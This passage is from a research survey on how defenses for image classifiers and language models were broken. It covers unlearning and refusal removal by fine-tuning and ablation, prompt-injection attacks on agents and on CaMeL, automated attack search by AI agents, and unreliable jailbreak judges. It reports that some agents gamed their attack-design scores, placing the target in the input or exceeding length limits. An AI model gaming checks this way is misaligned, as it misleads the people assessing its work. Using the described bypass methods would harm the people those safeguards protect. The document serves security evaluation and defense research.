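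The first version also describes where the agents got stuck. They had to work through four steps: run the defense, make it differentiable, try the fast gradient sign method, and extend that to an iterative attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11.

Many failures had little to do with security. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Other failures came from obfuscated gradients. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented step that added up the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction. BPDA, a general way around such steps, had been available since 2018. Putting a published attack on a defense into the agent's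 context hardly improved its success.

A score of 37% leaves 63% of the defenses unbroken, and some of those may not be breakable. The collection includes at least one form of adversarial training. One of the better adversarially trained networks of 2019 kept 53% accuracy under attack, down from 85%, and a network that kept that much against a perfect attacker would still count as unbroken. A successful attack doesn't always refute the original paper, either. The team warns that it may have simplified some defenses or used poor settings. It also counts a defense as broken when nearly half of its original accuracy remains, whereas human researchers often reduced accuracy to almost zero.

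The latest model with published scores is Claude Opus 4, from 2025. These scores probably understate what current agents can do, because the share of real defenses broken by a single agent more than doubled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.

### Agents that improve attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) covers more recent models, and its agents had to write better general-purpose algorithms for attacking language models rather than break one defense. They started with the code and results of more than 30 earlier methods, most of them derived from GCG. An agent would propose a method, implement it, test it within a fixed limit on computation and use the result to plan the next one, usually for about 100 rounds.

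These methods look for a short string x, added to the prompt, that makes the model write a chosen target text. They minimize

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p( tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁ ),

where tᵢ is the i-th token of the target and p is the probability the model gives it. If the target has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30 = 2.99. Raising both probabilities to 0.9 lowers it to 0.21. Computing gradients of this loss requires the model's weights, so the attacks are white-box.

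In the first experiment, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agents developed their methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested those methods on 40 others. The best earlier method got 47.5% of the 40 requests past the model. Two independent runs of the agents produced methods that reached 75% and 80%. The earlier methods achieved an almost perfect loss on the development request but did worse on new ones, so the agents improved on them mainly by finding methods that generalized.

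In the second experiment, the AI agents developed attack methods using random target texts and three models unrelated to the final test. The researchers then tested these methods on MetaSecAlign, where the injected text had to make the model write a particular word. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best methods from Opus 4.6 and from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, succeeded every time. The best valid method from GPT-5.5 succeeded 92% of the time, and the best earlier method, after automatic tuning, 82%. Methods from a fourth model, GLM-5.1, did worse than the tuned earlier methods in the development task.

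The agents mostly recombined existing methods and adjusted their settings. One algorithm that succeeded against the safeguard model combined two published methods. The agents' few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. Opus 4.6 did much better with access to the earlier work. It reached a loss of 0.12 when it started with the full collection and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, even though it could still search the internet.

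Some agents also improved their scores without improving the attack. GPT-5.5 found that placing the target text inside the input lowered the loss, but this was useless as a general method. After Claude ran out of real improvements, it lengthened the added string beyond its limit and tried many random seeds. Tests on requests new to the agents exposed these tricks.

*Claudini* argues that new defenses should at least survive attacks developed this way, which it treats as an automated form of adaptive attack. That description fits the experiment on the safeguard model, which the agents attacked directly, but fits the second experiment less well because the agents never saw MetaSecAlign. They produced a stronger general attack, and a defense designed to withstand it might still fail against an attacker who studied the defense. Nasr and colleagues had also already broken MetaSecAlign, reaching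 96% without gradients in scenarios where the attack had to make an agent take harmful actions instead of writing one word.

### Cheaper attacks and newer models

An attacker on the internet usually has neither the model's weights nor a filter's confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation. Its attacker can see only how often an injection succeeds and doesn't know which defense is in place. A language model uses the earlier attempts and their success rates to infer what kind of defense might explain the results, then writes the next injection. This repeats for a small number of rounds.

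On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defenses tested kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. AutoDojo's attacks got past four of those five. Against PIGuard, they raised the success rate from 0% to 28%, well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached on a different model with more feedback and a larger budget. The fifth defense, Progent, resisted AutoDojo's attacks because it limits the agent to tool calls that follow from the user's request, so it doesn't need to recognize an injection.

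Recent models resist most simple injections even without an added defense. *AgentDyn* (2026), another benchmark, reports that standard attack templates succeeded at most 5% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks its team designed by hand for each scenario succeeded 2.1%, 5.6% and 3.0% of the time, respectively. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense, tested AutoDojo against an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it improved little on the original attacks.

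These low rates may reflect weak attacks more than robust models. Against GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate was 2.1% in *AgentDyn* but 75% for the search attack of Nasr and colleagues. The benchmarks differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. *AgentDyn* concludes that attacks currently lag behind defenses and that finding strong attacks on the newest models is still an open problem.

A model's usual behavior can also interfere with the test. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, while the benchmark was designed for models that act immediately. Asking first could protect real users if they read the question before agreeing.

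### CaMeL and defense by design

Progent is one of a group of defenses that assume a model may treat an injected instruction as genuine and try to limit the consequences. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a program listing the actions to take. A quarantined model processes the untrusted data but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program.

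Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and email him the notes. The privileged model writes a program that opens the notes, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the email. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete all files, it has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files and the model that wrote it never reads the notes.

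The attacker can still interfere with the data. A sentence in the notes might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then send the notes to the attacker. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security policies before every tool call. A policy might forbid sending private notes to anyone not already allowed to read them.

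Nasr and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop CaMeL, left it and similar designs out of their study because their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and make systems noticeably less useful.

Later tests support both points. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without its policies. Without the policies, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against an agent running the model MiMo-v2.5. With them, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The paper proposes a rival system and reports nearly perfect security for it with no loss of usefulness, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

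*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar trade-off between security and completing tasks. None of the systems it tested, including the one with no defense, failed on a selection of existing AgentDojo attacks. Newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense, 20% with MELON, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and 27.5% with CaMeL. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that there were only about 40 cases and that CaMeL failed once. The test doesn't show how PromptArmor would do against an attacker who adapted to it.

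CaMeL's protection is weakest when the user lets untrusted data decide what the agent does. In the reruns without policies, two injections succeeded on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model had written a program that could carry out whatever the file asked for, which gave the attacker control again. CaMeL's original evaluation had also recorded two successful injections. One was a similar case, in which a document told the agent what to pay, and CaMeL's threat model excluded such cases. The other was a scoring error that occurred when the agent quoted a hotel review word for word.

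Such requests are a problem for other defenses too. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user had specified and found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and let the content determine what the agent should do. They consider loosely specified requests typical of how people use agents, so a defense that works only when the user spells out every action would leave much ordinary use unprotected.

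Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap in CaMeL when several agents work together. They used CaMeL to protect each of three agents, which queried a database, sent messages and coordinated the other two. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but an attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated the database text as untrusted and followed their original programs. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction and added a step to its program to send the email.

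Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, so the privileged models see only the instructions. On a multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is a poor measure of how serious the gap is, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it directly, as in the job-applicant example.

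Multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The team ran its CaMeL agents without security policies because the results would have depended on which policies it chose. The measured loss therefore excludes the effect of these policies, which had reduced usefulness more than any other part of CaMeL in the reruns. The repaired system still needs them to stop an attacker from changing the data inside an otherwise correct program.

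## Shared causes of failure and differences between the cases

Most of the broken defenses left the original weakness in place, and most of the attacks on them used ideas that researchers already had.

| Case | Claim | What the defense changed | What it left in place | Access the attacker needed | New idea needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Adversarial examples become hard to find | Size of the logits | Adversarial examples at similar distances | Weights, or another network to transfer from | No |
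| Ten detectors | Adversarial examples can be recognized | Added a detector | Images that fool classifier and detector together | None beyond the classifier for some, the detector or a copy for others | No, the detector became part of the target |
| Seven ICLR 2018 defenses | White-box robustness | Gradients | Adversarial examples | Weights | For some: BPDA and reparameterization |
| Thirteen defenses retested in 2020 | Robustness, usually after an adaptive test | Layers, losses, inputs or added detectors | Adversarial examples | Weights | No |
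| Sabre | More robust than the best earlier defense | Added a noise filter | Adversarial examples | Weights | No |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | Robustness with little or no adversarial training | How inner layers combine into an answer | Most adversarial examples | Weights | No |
| Unlearning with RMU | Dangerous knowledge is gone | Activations on forbidden topics | Most of the knowledge | Weights for most of it, chat for some | No |
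| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | Whether the model answers | The ability to answer | Weights or activations | Ablation was new, but fine-tuning already worked |
| RepNoise and TAR | Safeguards survive fine-tuning | How the model responds to harmful training | Recoverable knowledge or behavior | Weights | No |
| SEAM | Harmful fine-tuning ruins the model | Gradients of harmful training | Harmful knowledge and a removable refusal | Weights | No |
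| Circuit breakers | Resistance to unseen attacks | Activations behind harmful text | Other ways to produce harmful text | Text input | No |
| JBShield | Jailbreaks show in the activations | Added a monitor | Jailbreaks that reach only one threshold | Weights | No |
| Eleven other defenses retested in 2025 | Attack success near zero, in most cases | Prompts, training, filters or secrets | Text that still diverts the model | Mostly text input, sometimes with a filter's score | No |

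Even BPDA had a close predecessor, the straight-through estimator, which other researchers had published in 2013. Athalye and colleagues describe it as the simplest form of BPDA. Nasr and colleagues say they proposed no fundamentally new attack on language models and that existing ideas were enough when applied carefully.

### A weakness that the usual search missed

Defensive distillation inflated a network's logits until its gradients rounded to zero, and k-Winners-Take-All made the loss jump up and down as the input changed. In both cases, adversarial examples still existed within the perturbation budget, and attackers found them once they had a usable direction to search in.

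Refusal training and RMU both left knowledge in the model. A user who asked directly got a refusal or gibberish, but the model could answer after an attacker removed a direction from its activations. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) lists quantization as another way unlearned knowledge has returned. Quantization rounds a model's weights, which can't teach it biology, so the knowledge behind any answers that reappear must have survived the unlearning.

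The same paper compares unlearning to an accidental backdoor, in which words from the forget set trigger bad output. If so, a harmless question containing one of these words should also get a worse answer, a side effect that the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes. This effect is expected if the model reacts to a topic, and hard to explain if it has simply lost some facts. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) similarly argues that many methods add wrong or irrelevant information while the original associations remain.

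### Defenses fitted to known attacks

One of the ten detectors caught nearly every example from older attacks but did much worse against a newer one. Filters such as PromptGuard, trained on known jailbreaks and injections, also failed when an attacker searched for new text. In most uses of machine learning, a model that handles 95% of cases is valuable because the other 5% seldom come up, but an attacker who finds one of those cases can use it every time.

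TAR is a less obvious example, because it recomputes its simulated attacks during training, as adversarial training does. To save computation, Tamirisa and colleagues took many of these attacks from different points in a single fine-tuning run. An attack that stops after 20 steps therefore shares all of them with one that stops after 24, so the attacks are less varied than their number suggests. This may partly explain why ordinary changes, such as a new random seed or learning-rate schedule, were enough to undo TAR. Deeb and Roger point out that TAR's paper had already shown a weakness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights instead of the whole model.

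### Tests weaker than published attacks

Weak tests explain how a paper can claim robustness that its model lacks, though they don't cause the vulnerability itself. Dhillon and colleagues tested stochastic activation pruning with one-step attacks although iterative ones were available. Guo and colleagues failed to break their own input transformations with white-box attacks and attributed this largely to the attacker not knowing the random choices. A method for averaging over such choices had appeared in 2017. To attack circuit breakers, Schwinn and Geisler strengthened the original embedding attack, partly by using only the sign of the gradient, as Goodfellow and his co-authors had done in 2014.

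Sometimes a plot of the loss would have been enough to raise doubts about a defense. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss of Ensemble Everything Everywhere around an image and found so many spikes and local minima that plain gradient descent was unlikely to work. Holding the defense's random choices fixed made the surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained.

The two ICLR 2018 defenses whose claims held up were better tested from the start. According to Athalye and colleagues, Mądry's team had run all the checks for masked gradients that Athalye's team later recommended. The team behind cascade adversarial training had used the Carlini–Wagner attack, so it claimed much less than competing teams did. Nasr and colleagues consider language-model defenses in 2025 to be worse tested than image defenses were a decade earlier.

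### Gradient masking compared with suppressed knowledge

RMU does something very close to gradient masking against an attacker who can change only the prompt. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) finds that RMU resists jailbreaks because the attacker can't work out which changes to the prompt would help. The paper counts this as robustness, whereas an evaluator of image classifiers would treat the same pattern as a reason to doubt that the attack was an adequate test. Łucki and colleagues got past this resistance by adapting the search for prompts.

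The comparison no longer holds when the attacker changes the weights. BPDA replaces a step that blocks useful gradients, but only while searching for an adversarial image, and that image must fool the original classifier. Fine-tuning produces a different model, whose answers are only indirect evidence about the original.

A fine-tuning attack would prove nothing in image classification because, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, someone who could fine-tune a classifier could simply train it to be inaccurate. Unlearning is different because the attacker wants correct answers, which are much harder to produce by accident than wrong ones. The attacker still has to show that the retraining didn't supply those answers, as Deeb and Roger did with invented birthdays. Adversarial examples don't need this control because anyone can run the original classifier on them.

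Masking and suppression also differ in how they affect ordinary users. Defensive distillation hardly affected accuracy on unaltered images, whereas RMU changes what a model says when someone asks about a forbidden topic. In this respect suppression is more like refusal training, and most of the attacks Łucki and colleagues tried worked on both. Arditi and Chughtai had already recovered much of the knowledge from an RMU model by removing one direction across all its layers.

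Suppression could therefore be enough for a company that keeps its weights secret, if it held up against every prompt. But human testers have already recovered some knowledge from an RMU model through chat alone. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) assumes an even weaker attacker, who only asks simple questions in various formats without optimizing them, and reports that unlearning methods still struggle to guarantee security.

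### A perturbation budget and a judgment of harm

An attack on an image classifier needs a limit on how much the image can change, because the correct label depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit, because developers want the model to withhold instructions for a weapon whatever the user types. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes attacks on language models hard to compare. The lack of a limit also allows trivial successes, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied.

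Most studies use another language model to judge which answers are harmful, and this judge can make the same mistakes as the defense. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge can recognize 80 of them. A defense that filters answers with a similar model blocks the same 80. The judge then labels the remaining 20 harmless, so the measured attack success rate is 0%. Human judges don't fully solve this problem, because a non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Prompt injection is easier to score when the attacker wants a specific action, such as sending an email, because a program can check whether the agent did it.

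Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a language model only has to never produce certain outputs, while a classifier has to keep recognizing guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless questions, which makes it hard even to define what the model must never say.

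### The cost of finding an attack

Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent, as needed, to attack image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues describe GCG, an attack on language models, as taking 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of 20 tokens. Language models are also usually much larger, and the optimized string may still work less well than what a skilled person writes by hand. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence that a defense works for a language model than for an image classifier.

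This also makes adversarial training harder to apply to text, because the training needs a strong attack at every step. Developers have used substitutes such as known jailbreaks or changes to the model's activations, but neither covers everything a user might type.

Attacks on the weights are comparatively easy. Weights are continuous numbers, so ordinary training methods work on them, and ablation needs no training. Testing a defense against these attacks is still laborious. Rando and colleagues note that the space of weights often has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the space of inputs, and that fine-tuning adds many settings that an evaluator can get wrong.

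### Behavior and stored knowledge

One misclassified image within the perturbation budget can refute a claim that a classifier is robust, because the claim is about the classifier's behavior. A claim that a model no longer knows something is about its weights, and the model's answers are only partial evidence of what the weights contain.

Ideally, unlearning would produce a model that matches one retrained without the unwanted data. This standard is precise when developers want to remove particular training examples, but it is hard to apply to a subject such as bioweapons, which overlaps with ordinary biology and may appear in a huge number of documents.

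Researchers disagree even about the threat model. Rando and colleagues describe unlearning as a white-box protection meant to stop any attacker, while Łucki and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, say that RMU assumed only black-box access. Deeb and Roger ask future papers to state whether a method is meant to remove information or only make it harder to reach. They concede that safety may not require complete removal, because a model could in principle resist every jailbreak while still containing the knowledge, but they object that nobody can test this reliably.

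Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that even after unlearning removes the relevant facts, a model could rebuild a dangerous capability from the harmless knowledge it keeps, for example by working out a chemical synthesis from general chemistry. They consider unlearning more promising for privacy, where the developer has to remove specific records rather than an ability.

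*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) extends the claim to abilities that a model doesn't have yet. It aims to prevent an attacker from teaching the model those abilities with data obtained later. To test this, an evaluator has to try to teach them to the model, because neither the released model's answers nor a search for hidden knowledge could show whether the defense works.

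### What the surviving defenses have in common

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing have kept most or all of the robustness claimed for them. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data and limiting an agent's actions, as CaMeL does, have also held up fairly well, but researchers have tried less often to break them.

These four defenses all limit what an attacker's search can find. Adversarial training reduces the number of images that have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. Smoothing guarantees that no adversarial example exists within a certain radius of the input. A model trained on filtered data has much less forbidden knowledge to recover, and CaMeL's privileged model writes its program without reading the text that contains the injection.

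Their claims also have limits that others can check, such as a perturbation budget, a certified radius, a body of excluded text or a security policy. Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial training and certified defenses were possible because researchers had defined the problem precisely, and they see little hope of equally principled defenses against jailbreaks in general. CaMeL partly avoids this difficulty because its policies restrict tool calls, which software can check without a definition of harmful text.

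Neither recomputing attacks during training nor a loss of usefulness is a reliable sign of a good defense, since both were true of TAR.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies adversarial training to a model's activations. During unlearning, a simulated attacker alters these activations to bring back the removed knowledge, and the model learns to resist. The paper reports that this made both gradient ascent and RMU harder to reverse by fine-tuning on a few examples. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a method that combines NPO with training that makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, and reports that it is as robust as TAR. TAR did poorly in later tests, so this comparison is weak evidence of robustness.

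## What a break proves, and when the attack paper is wrong

A successful attack can show that a defense's claim is false under its own threat model. It takes further experiments to show that the defense's mechanism gives no robustness, and a proof to show that the defense's aim is impossible. Attack papers can also be wrong, and researchers disagree about how useful it is to keep breaking defenses.

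### False claims and failed mechanisms

When Tramèr and colleagues attacked asymmetrical adversarial training, they showed only that its reported accuracy was too high. One version of the defense still had 37% accuracy under attack, far more than an undefended classifier usually has, so the method may well contribute something. To show that it doesn't, they would have had to attack the same network without the method and find that it was at least as accurate.

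Athalye and colleagues compared adversarial training with and without thermometer encoding and found that it worked better without the encoding. They also attributed the original result to the weak attack that the encoding's designers had used. An explanation like this helps rule out a bug or a bad setting as the only reason a defense failed.

That is still evidence about one encoding on one dataset. The case against a mechanism is stronger when several defenses that share it all fail. Nasr and colleagues broke three prompt-injection filters, all small classifiers trained on known attacks, and report that attacks kept working when they combined several filters. This is good evidence that such classifiers don't stop an adaptive attacker, but much weaker evidence about filters built in other ways.

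### Why no case here shows that an aim is impossible

Carlini argued about Sabre that an attacker with a large enough budget can turn every picture the same gray. This is the only argument in these cases that holds for every possible defense, and it fails at the usual budget of 8 steps, where no single picture is within reach of all the others. At small budgets, certified defenses prove that some robustness is possible.

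The closest result to a general impossibility proof concerns an artificial dataset. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work by some of the same researchers, who trained networks on this dataset. An attacker could reliably find errors even when a network misclassified fewer than one ordinary input in 100 million. The networks were already close to the greatest ℓ2 robustness possible at their error rate, so a defense could make them more robust only by making them more accurate. Gilmer and colleagues note that nobody had shown the same for image datasets. Even on the artificial dataset, a network that made no errors would have no adversarial examples.

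A long series of failures doesn't prove that robust defenses are impossible. In his 2022 talk, Carlini contrasted the field with symmetric-key cryptography, which took less than six years to produce AES, a cipher he called "basically perfect". After more than six years, machine-learning researchers were still publishing defenses "broken by undergrads". That is a reason for pessimism, but certified robustness on ImageNet had surprised Carlini, so even an expert can underestimate what is possible.

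Harm has no formal definition, which Rando and colleagues see as an obstacle to principled defenses against jailbreaks. Without one, it is equally hard to prove that no such defense can exist.

### How an attack paper can be wrong

The first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere accidentally exceeded the threat model, which invalidated its results. The corrected attack still removed most of the claimed robustness, so the original conclusion held.

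An attack can fairly go outside a defense's threat model if the paper says so. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues by changing only background pixels, those more than two steps away from any bright part of the digit, with no limit on the size of the change. Accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across the digit at a random angle, which fooled the network after a median of six queries. They said plainly that nobody had broken the defense within its stated limit, so their experiment shows how narrow the claim was without suggesting that it was false.

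An attacker can reimplement a defense incorrectly, as Carlini did with stochastic activation pruning. When attacking an unlearning method, the attacker may teach the model the answers that the attack supposedly recovered. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on some facts and tested it on unrelated ones.

Counting the best of many tries is legitimate if the attacker could try that often, but comparing the result with that of an attack given fewer tries is misleading. Suppose each try has a 3% chance of success. An attack with one try succeeds 3% of the time, and one with 50 independent tries succeeds 78% of the time, even though each try is equally likely to work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons like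 this. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that a single success rate can hide large differences between variants of the same attack.

Many tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, 100 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each harmful request without changing the request. Keyword matching, which looks for typical refusal phrases, counted at least one success for every request, and a language-model judge did so for 50% of them.

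They see the 50% as a sign that refusal training only makes harmful answers less likely. That is plausible, but some of the 50% may be the judge's mistakes. The choice of judge mattered even more for attacks written in languages with little training data, where the measured success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with the language model as judge.

### Language-model judges tested against people

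In March 2026, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported that automated judges do little better than chance on the answers that attacks produce. The team drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and used them to attack four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The five attacks were:

- asking directly, many times over
- GCG
- a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide its search
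- PAIR
- Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the characters of a request and tries up to 10,000 times.

People then rated 6,642 answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 or more as harmful. (One passage gives the number as 6,442.) The team rated 2,370 answers itself and hired labelers for the rest. When the team checked 90 labeling assignments, it agreed with the labels 95% of the time on whether an answer was harmful. Labelers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

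Four widely used judges then classified 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Moving a judge's threshold didn't help much. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the JailJudge model ranked a random harmful answer above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Agreement between judges didn't reliably mean that they were right, because on some requests they were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

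These figures cover only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so they don't mean that a judge is wrong about half of everything it reads. The team's sample left out the many plain refusals that are easy to classify. But papers count flagged answers as successes, so errors among them matter most. The paper counts 1,437 of the labeled answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, which is 22% and 78%, but it prints the two percentages the other way round. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that answers became rarer as the harmfulness rating rose.

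To correct for false successes, the team multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack, which is the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. An attack with a success rate of 80% and a precision of 25% has a corrected rate of 20%. It then ranks below an attack with a success rate of 40% and a precision of 75%, which has a corrected rate of 30%. In one comparison in the paper, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

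The correction can lower the success rate too much when an attack produces several flagged answers to the same request. If the judge's precision is 25% and its errors are independent, ten flagged answers have a 94% chance of including at least one harmful answer. The errors probably aren't independent, so the true rate is between 25% and 94%. The team recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before counting a success.

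Other judges have done better. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) had people check 500 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. On one small model, 79% of the successes claimed by the HarmBench judge were really harmful, compared with only 14% for a judge called Granite and 88% for answers that both had flagged. Agreement between judges was useful there, but an evaluator still has to check a judge on the model and attack in question and can't rely on its accuracy elsewhere.

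This problem doesn't affect the image-classifier breaks, prompt injections that a program can score, or the attacks that Nasr and colleagues checked by hand. It is more likely to affect the ablation attacks on SEAM and TAR, because Kuo and colleagues counted the best of 96 edits and used an automated judge. Far fewer edits also worked against SEAM, so that break probably doesn't depend on the number of tries, but its exact success rate is uncertain.

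### The dispute over the value of breaking defenses

Carlini argues that leading conferences keep accepting papers with errors that a reader could find without running any code. Besides Sabre, he cites a paper from the same security conference a year earlier. It reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by 1 can already turn any image into any other. The paper also claimed that its defense resisted an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of a handwritten digit's image, although almost all of these digits lie entirely within that area.

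Public breaks of such papers are still necessary to correct the record, although Carlini largely accepts that they teach nobody anything new, and called his first attack on Sabre "entirely uninteresting". Better reviewing would catch these errors with less effort, but the papers were accepted even though he had already helped write guidance for reviewers.

Gilmer and colleagues object to the threat model itself. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make invisible changes and found none. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. People who illegally stream boxing matches evade copyright filters by cropping the video, because their viewers don't mind.

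An attacker could also submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, and many defenses make this easier. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks from 95.2% to 87.3%, so this attacker would need about 8 images on average instead of 21.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees with part of this in a separate passage. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. A robust model is then worth its lost accuracy only if attackers appear often enough. In one comparison, they had to be present at least 7.1% of the time.

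Carlini and his co-authors reply that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against larger ones. This justifies attack papers more than it justifies the defenses. Gilmer and colleagues' objection has less force for language models, because real users write jailbreaks and can type whatever they like.

Rando and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry, that research on language models has lost the ability to measure progress by taking on realistic attackers. They say that it is hard to define harm and search for prompts, and that companies change their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to test the same system. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress, and recommend narrower problems that researchers can state formally.

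Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field is right to work on real threats, and that newer models are harder to attack. They answer that a model can resist most attacks and still fail against the strongest, and that poor evaluations make it hard to tell how much has improved. But narrow problems have a drawback too. Goodfellow and his co-authors had hoped that solving the small-change problem would help with others, but Gilmer and colleagues say the best solutions did not generalize. Rando and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say whether a paper is meant to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and to judge it accordingly.

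A defense may also be worth having even if it only makes attacks harder. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies use malware detectors they know to be imperfect, mostly against attackers with little incentive to evade them. A social media site might ban a user after one forbidden upload, which would stop even an attack that needs only six tries. Rando and colleagues accept that layers of safeguards have protected users, but object that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems.

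Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard. They say that a defense that can be broken with a day's computation on a cluster of processors doesn't have the kind of security that cryptography provides. That is true, but needing a day's computation may still deter many attackers. However, a near-zero success rate against old attacks doesn't measure how much work a new attack would take. If others can reuse the new attack, only one person may have to do that work.

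### Proposed practices

Carlini and colleagues ask for a precise threat model, because without one a claim is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". Anyone who claims that a defense makes attacks harder should likewise state how much computation or how many queries it is supposed to withstand.

They also ask researchers to release their code and the exact trained model they tested, with a single command that runs the whole defense, because rebuilding a defense is slow. Athalye's team spent five times as long reimplementing the ICLR 2018 defenses as evaluating them.

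Once a defense's design is final, its developers should run adaptive attacks on the complete defense. Carlini and colleagues provide a checklist but warn against following it mechanically. A worthless defense could satisfy every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues doesn't satisfy them all. Nasr and colleagues add that developers of language-model defenses should try to break their own defenses by hand, since they know the design best.

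Attack papers need checks too. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a new attack on already broken defenses and on models built to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there, its failure against a new defense is weak evidence that the defense works. For jailbreaks, Nguyen and colleagues recommend a clear definition of success, the same number of answers for every method, and a validated judge.

Developers have a stake in the result, so outsiders should test the defense as well. Carlini estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people could do this for image classifiers. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next image-classifier defense that appears at a leading security conference before he publishes his own attack on it. Nasr and colleagues urge companies to give human testers the details of every defense in the system.

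Publishing an attack can help people who want to misuse it. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this but consider silence more dangerous, because companies would go on deploying defenses that only appear to work. Their argument is strongest for attacks on research prototypes and for general methods, and weaker for a ready-made attack on a product in use or on an open-weight model that its developer can't recall. Withholding the working prompts reduces the risk of misuse but makes the attack paper harder for others to check.
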